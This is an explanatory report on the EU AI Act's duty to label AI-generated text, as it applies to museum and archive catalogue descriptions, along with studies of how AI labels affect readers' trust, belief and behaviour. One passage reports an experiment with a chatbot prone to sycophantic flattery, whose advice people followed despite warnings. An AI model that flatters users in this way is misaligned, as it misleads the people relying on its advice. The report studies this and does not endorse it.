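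Deployers must disclose that AI has generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public "on matters of public interest". The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

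Providers have a separate duty to mark AI output in a form that software can detect. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed this duty for some systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The amendments gave deployers no extra time to label public-interest text.

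For a museum with a backlog of drafts, the publication date matters more than the date of writing. Text published before 2 August needs no label under this rule, but a description that a model drafted in June and the museum published in September needs one if it concerns a matter of public interest and nobody reviewed it.

The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. In July, the Commission and the EU's AI Board confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026). Deployers who sign must use the EU's AI icon or an equivalent label (Slaughter and May, *Transparency of AI-generated content*). They also commit to policies for review before publication (IRIS Legal Observations, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated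 Content*). An institution that doesn't sign can comply in other ways, but regulators will probably ask it for more information.

### Does a catalogue record count?

A record in an online catalogue is clearly published, and most descriptions inform the public by giving facts, though a one-word tag may be too short to count. It is harder to decide whether a description concerns a matter of public interest. The European Commission includes politics, justice, fundamental rights and any cultural or scientific development that may be a subject of public debate. It counts an AI summary of a news article about a town council's decision, but not fantasy novels or ordinary product descriptions. None of its examples comes from a museum or archive.

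On that reading, a description of a jeweller's punch almost certainly needs no label, but a description of secret-police files, or of an object that another country wants returned, probably does. Much of a typical collection lies between these cases, and deciding record by record which descriptions need a label could take as long as reviewing the drafts. The safest course for an EU institution is to label all its unreviewed AI descriptions.

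The rules are less clear for visual descriptions and transcripts. The Commission excludes captions and alt text from the providers' duty to mark output, but this doesn't settle whether a museum must label a long visual description. The Commission also excludes output that merely reproduces existing content. This might cover a faithful transcript, but it is harder to argue that it covers one in which the model has changed a name.

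Answers to individuals mostly fall outside the rule on published text. The Commission does not treat a private letter, or a chatbot's news summary that only one user can see, as published. The separate duty to tell people they are using a chatbot still applies, even if someone reviews the answers.

The Act can cover a deployer outside the EU that foresees people in the EU using its AI output, so an American museum's website might be within its scope. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher, though fines must be proportionate.

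### What counts as review

The Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text, including checking the facts. Spell-checking, quick approval, automated checks and simply having an editorial policy do not count.

Under this standard, Cleveland's similarity score would not count as human review. A clean sample of 300 descriptions would not count as review of the other 67,700, because nobody had read them. A curator who spends two minutes comparing a draft with the photograph and the old record, as at Te Papa, might well meet the standard. It is less clear whether volunteers would, because the reviewer also needs professional judgement. If a museum publishes first and reviews later, as in Washington, any text covered by the rule would need a label until it is reviewed.

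The exception also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review. For example, a museum in Vienna might approve a German description of a subject of public interest and then have a model translate it into English and French. Somebody must then review the translations too, or the museum must label them.

The institution itself can hold editorial responsibility, but readers should be able to find its contact details easily, and these can go in the website's terms and conditions. Putting the AI label only there is not enough, because the Commission expects readers to notice it without opening menus or reading terms of use. A note visible only in the full MARC record would probably not meet this expectation.

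### What the exception encourages

Because review can remove the duty to label, an institution that dislikes AI labels has a reason to pay for proper checking. But adding a label to a website's template might take an afternoon, while reviewing a collection the size of Cleveland's would take one person more than a year. A museum that doesn't mind the label can put it on all its descriptions, publish them unreviewed and still comply with Article 50, even if hundreds of them are wrong.

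Institutions where staff expect a label to put readers off have the most incentive to review AI-written text, and also the most reason to call a quick approval a review. The Commission says a quick approval doesn't count, but readers can't tell the difference because the text would appear without a label either way. Anyone can complain to the national authority, so an institution that relies on the exception for reviewed text should record who checked each text and which sources they used.

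The exception may also lead institutions to delete all trace of AI use once a review is finished. Article 50 does not require this, and they can still label reviewed text or record its origin in a field for staff.

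## Do AI labels change how readers treat the text?

Readers may react to an AI label in several ways. They may say they don't want AI text at all, rate the text lower, believe less of it, or behave differently, such as by opening the source, reporting an error or leaving the page. These reactions don't always occur together, so a study that measures one is weak evidence about the others.

### What people say they want

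The American Alliance of Museums (AAM) asked a representative sample of 2,045 US adults two questions about AI between 20 and 23 January 2026. AAM's *AI in Museums and Community Trust* (2026) gives the wording. For the first question, AAM mentioned that AI has changed the way many people receive content and asked respondents to choose one answer to "Which of the following best describes your expectations?"

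| Answer, in summary | Share |
|---|---|
| I expect people to develop everything a museum publishes, including exhibitions and emails | 43% |
| Staff may use AI for emails and general website text, but not for exhibition text | 29% |
| Staff may use AI to brainstorm ideas for exhibition text, but not to write it | 19% |
| Staff may use AI whenever they want, including in exhibitions | 9% |

These figures are not separate approval ratings, because someone who accepts AI anywhere also accepts it in emails. At least 38 per cent therefore accept AI-written emails, not 29. The share could be as high as 57 per cent, because the answer about brainstorming doesn't mention emails. AAM uses the higher figure when it reports that only 43 per cent rejected AI in emails. The figure of 9 per cent for those who accept AI-written exhibition text is more certain.

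The 43 per cent figure is also ambiguous, because "I expect" can express a demand or an assumption. A person who assumed that museums still write everything themselves could have chosen that answer without objecting to AI.

The second question was whether people want to know when a museum uses AI to write. Forty-five per cent want to know every time. Another 36 per cent want to know about exhibitions and the like, but not about emails or general website text, and 19 per cent don't need to know. So about four in five want a label on AI text in an exhibition.

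It is less clear what they want for a catalogue record, which appears on a website but gives facts like an exhibition label. None of the answers described an AI draft that a curator had checked, although American University and Te Papa work this way. Some of the 43 per cent might accept such a draft.

The angriest opinions come from AAM's 2025 survey of museum-goers, in which people brought up AI unprompted in answer to an open question about trust. One wrote that AI-generated content would make them "seriously consider not visiting anymore". AAM quotes such comments to illustrate themes and does not count them. Comments like this one are also predictions, and people often predict their own behaviour badly.

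### How people rate AI text

In tests at Emory University in Atlanta, 96 of 118 participants (81 per cent) preferred AI or "hybrid" titles and descriptions to the old human-written ones. Roke describes the tests in *Metadata Remediation through Human-AI Collaboration*. They used the Langmuir collection, which holds more than 12,000 photographs of African American life. The project recruited students and staff at the entrance to the university's main library.

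One of the samples was a studio portrait of the performer Blanch Thompson. The old description added only the studio's name to what was already in the title, and an undergraduate complained that it "didn't say much about the picture". Anthropic's Claude described her costume and transcribed the captions, but misspelled her name as "Blach" in the title. The hybrid version, for which Claude worked through the task in steps, had the right name and explained that she managed a troupe called the Brown Skin Models.

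Neither the slides nor the abstract of Roke's talk in *Metadata Remediation through AI Collaboration* states whether participants knew which text came from AI. The participants liked the text, but this is evidence that a label need not put people off only if they knew. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but less so once they learned it.

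The result also depends on what the AI text is compared with. In the Mainz experiment, participants rated descriptions written by specialists higher than the AI ones. At Emory, the AI text was compared with thin old records. Many archives have records like these, so the comparison is realistic, but it does not show that readers prefer AI descriptions to those of a cataloguer who had enough time to write them.

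Readers can like a description without noticing its errors, such as a wrong word in an inscription. When Emory later evaluated the output of its prototype, 68 per cent met the standard for accuracy, and most of the problems were transcription errors. Similarly, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026), in *‘Appears to be about’*, found that about 70 per cent of the elements were accurate in 140 records that ChatGPT had drafted for the archive of 4-H, an American youth organisation.

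To isolate the effect of a label, researchers show people identical content with different labels. The experiments closest to museums use artworks. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that 565 participants in one study rated paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated" instead of "human-created". This effect may not extend to labels on catalogue records, which concern only who described the work, because someone who values a painter's effort may not care who wrote the description.

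Schilke and Reimann's research on disclosure is probably more relevant. Across 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI, whether or not they had already suspected this. The drop occurred because participants saw using AI as less legitimate. *LLM or Human?* reports that the experiments covered trust in organisations as well as individuals, and that the drop was smaller among people with a positive view of AI.

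*LLM or Human?* cites a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of the text equally with and without an AI label, but thought writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. A museum that labels its descriptions may therefore lose some of its readers' trust even if they think the descriptions are fine.

### Whether people believe the text

In 2024, Altay and Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues report in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) that this happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Altay and Gilardi attributed the effect to people taking "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved.

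Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested the same effect in a larger study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a round "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the article to ChatGPT.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by about 3 per cent of its range. The label did not measurably change support for the policy or people's general concern about misinformation.

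Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The penalty for the AI label works out at roughly 0.08 points in that group and 0.24 in the other. When the survey ran in mid-2024, 53 per cent of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity caused part of the penalty. If so, the penalty may be smaller now.

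Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured belief more directly, by asking 1,601 Americans for their opinion on a policy before and after they read an argument about it. GPT-4o wrote a 100-word argument on each of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Each participant read one. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The table gives average results on scales of 0 to 100.

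| Label | Rise in support for the argument's position | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. Older people were an exception, as the message persuaded them about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. Nearly 95 per cent of participants who saw the AI label believed that AI had written the message, so they had not overlooked the label.

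The accuracy ratings conflict with the British result. Gallegos and colleagues could have detected a drop of 4 points out of 100, so the conflict is probably not due to chance. Their label called the model an expert, which may have helped the message, while the British label named ChatGPT. Museum labels are closer to the British wording. American University's warning about accuracy is less flattering than either and could have a larger effect.

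Two experiments from 2026 tested labels on chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with an AI disclosure and the EU's label for AI-generated content. In the labelled group, 97.8 per cent remembered the label afterwards. The paper found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion.

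*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a chatbot prone to flattery. A basic AI disclosure had no measurable effect on what they thought of the chatbot. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced their trust in it but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

Results from older studies are more mixed. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the label named AI rather than a human as the author. These ratings don't measure whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. In another study the survey covers, people thought an adviser was less competent after learning it was AI, but they were just as willing to use its advice.

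### Why a lower rating need not mean less belief

A rating is partly an opinion about the author. When readers decide whether to accept an argument, they can also consider its facts and reasons, which a label doesn't change. The messages in the American experiment cited statistics and named experts, which may have mattered more to readers than who wrote the messages.

Readers may also have no alternative to what the AI text says. If an AI description dates a photograph to 1920 and a visitor has no other information, the AI label might make the visitor less confident in that date, but it doesn't provide a different one. The visitor will probably still think of the photograph as being from 1920.

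Wang and colleagues suggest that strong existing opinions could explain why the British label did not change support for basic income. Such opinions can't explain the American result, because Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views. Catalogue readers are more like the American participants in this respect, since hardly anyone has an opinion about the date of a photograph they have never seen.

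Some of the difference between ratings and belief may come from how researchers measure them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that most labelling experiments collect opinions only after people have finished looking. A low score might mean either that the label changed what people saw or that it changed only what they were willing to say about it.

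Small effects on persuasion are also hard to detect. If a label had removed a tenth of a message's effect in the American experiment, support would have risen by about nine points instead of ten. The margin of error was nearly two points, so the experiment could not have reliably detected a loss of that size. The experiments are good evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

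All of these messages were about policy. A historian deciding whether to cite a creator's name has more reason to doubt the text, and more practice at doing so, than someone answering an online survey. Researchers could test this directly by giving historians catalogue records with and without labels and asking which dates they would use without checking.

### Checking, complaining and leaving

Prajod and colleagues measured readers' behaviour in a laboratory study of news articles. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed results from 34. Everyone read four articles without a notice, then eight more with either a one-line notice about AI or a detailed one. The detailed notice described what the AI had done, confirmed that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

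After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. At the end of each set of four, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
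| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Participants checked more when an article carried a notice, which is what an archive would want, but the notice may not be the cause. The articles without a notice always came first, and participants believed that their tokens were limited, so careful people may have saved tokens for the later articles, which had notices. Eight participants said they had spent a token because they were on the last article.

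Interest in the topic was a more common reason for checking than trust, and only four people mentioned AI. The researchers had told everyone to read the notice, an instruction that visitors to a museum's website don't get. Even so, six of the 40 people missed or skipped it at least once, so the researchers left out their results.

Visitors to the Denver Art Museum objected to an AI-generated picture of a statue, but they might not have if its label hadn't disclosed this. This is only one example, though, and an AI-generated description of an everyday object, such as a teaspoon, is unlikely to make anyone as angry.

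A museum could test its own notices by showing them to a random half of its online visitors and comparing how many in each half enlarge the photograph, report an error or leave. In the EU, it could do this only with text that the law doesn't require it to label. The test would need many visitors because very few people report errors. If one in a thousand visitors reports an error when there is no notice, detecting a rise to two in a thousand would take about 23,500 visitors in each group.

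Staff should also count how many of the reports are right. A notice that doubles the number of reports mostly creates work if the extra ones come from people who distrust AI and have found no mistake.

### Does a label make unlabelled text seem truer?

If some records have an AI label, readers might assume that the others are reliable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research on disputed claims in which putting warnings on only some items made the rest seem more credible. An AI label is different because it doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. Wang and colleagues mention the risk that people will trust false, unlabelled text too much, but their experiment could not test this because each participant saw only one article.

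In a study of Airbnb hosts' profiles, attributing some profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Humans had written all of them. A museum that labels a few hundred AI records in an otherwise human-written catalogue may therefore see a larger drop in trust than one that labels nearly everything.

Readers don't necessarily assume that a person wrote unlabelled text. When Gallegos and colleagues gave people an AI-written message without a label, 39 per cent thought a person had written it, 31 per cent thought it was AI and the rest were unsure. Quality may influence these guesses. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people looking at unlabelled artworks tended to credit the ones they liked to humans, whoever had made them. This is a correlation, so it could also mean that people like a work more once they believe a human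 made it.

Readers can also become suspicious of text that people wrote. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes Amazon as a place where readers may suspect any book because they can't verify where it came from. Similarly, a visitor who learns that a museum uses AI might start to doubt the descriptions its curators wrote.

Labelling some records as AI-generated could plausibly make readers trust unlabelled records more, but this is unproven. A museum could test it by showing two groups the same unlabelled records, mixed with AI records that are labelled for only one group. If the group that saw labels rated the other records as more accurate than the second group did, that would support the claim.

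This result would be worrying for catalogues, because a missing label does not indicate quality. Readers who assumed it did would have trusted the incorrect titles of the Puerto Rican radio recordings more.

### Does "reviewed by a person" restore trust?

If people distrust AI headlines because they imagine that nobody checked them, as Altay and Gilardi suggest, telling them that somebody did should help. In the news study, about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed notice, and some thought the one-line version lacked important information, including whether a human had approved the article.

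The detailed notice did not raise trust. For lifestyle articles, trust was lower than with the one-line notice. Different groups of readers saw the two notices, so the order of the articles can't explain the difference. Fewer people wanted to subscribe as well. The study can't show that the mention of review failed, because the detailed notice was also longer and described the AI's work. That description may have lowered trust by more than the mention of review raised it. A fair test would use two notices that differ only in the words "reviewed by an editor".

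An AI label may work better if it names the text's sources. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which readers trusted AI-labelled news less, but the effect was weaker when the article listed its sources. An archive could write "Drafted by AI from the photograph and the donor's notes; checked by an archivist", so that readers could look at the same notes. Most of the participants who preferred a short notice suggested one that expands to give more detail, which would suit a catalogue page.

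Restoring readers' trust is desirable only if the review was good. In the experiment with doctors, a notice that a physician had reviewed the reply would have been true of every message, including those with errors the doctors missed. An institution that wants to use such a notice should know what share of errors its reviewers catch, or at least be able to say what they compared the draft with.

### Does a notice on every record help readers find the wrong ones?

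Putting the same AI notice on every description alerts readers to possible errors but doesn't by itself help them find the errors. If 680 of Cleveland's 68,000 descriptions were wrong, or 1 per cent, a reader checking labelled descriptions would find one error in every hundred on average, the same rate as without the notice.

In a mixed catalogue, the notice helps a little if AI records are wrong more often than human ones. For example, if 5,000 AI records have an error rate of 4 per cent and 5,000 human records have a rate of 2 per cent, the overall rate is 3 per cent. Seeing the notice raises a reader's estimate of the chance that a record is wrong from 3 to 4 per cent. If the old human records have more errors, as they may in a neglected collection, readers who use the notice to decide what to check will check the more accurate records.

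A label's wording can weaken it further. American University Library lists only the fields that "may" include AI text, so a reader who doubts a date can't tell from the list whether AI supplied it. The Altay and Gilardi result also suggests that labels make readers slightly more doubtful of true and false statements alike, which doesn't help them tell a right date from a wrong one.

A more specific notice could help. Suppose half of Cleveland's 680 wrong descriptions are among 3,400 that mention an unverified inscription. Marking those 3,400 "inscription not checked" would direct readers to a group in which one description in ten is wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall. Readers would also know which words to compare with the photograph. The museum would first have to find out which kinds of descriptions contain the most errors, and it could also use that information to decide which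 ones its staff should check next.
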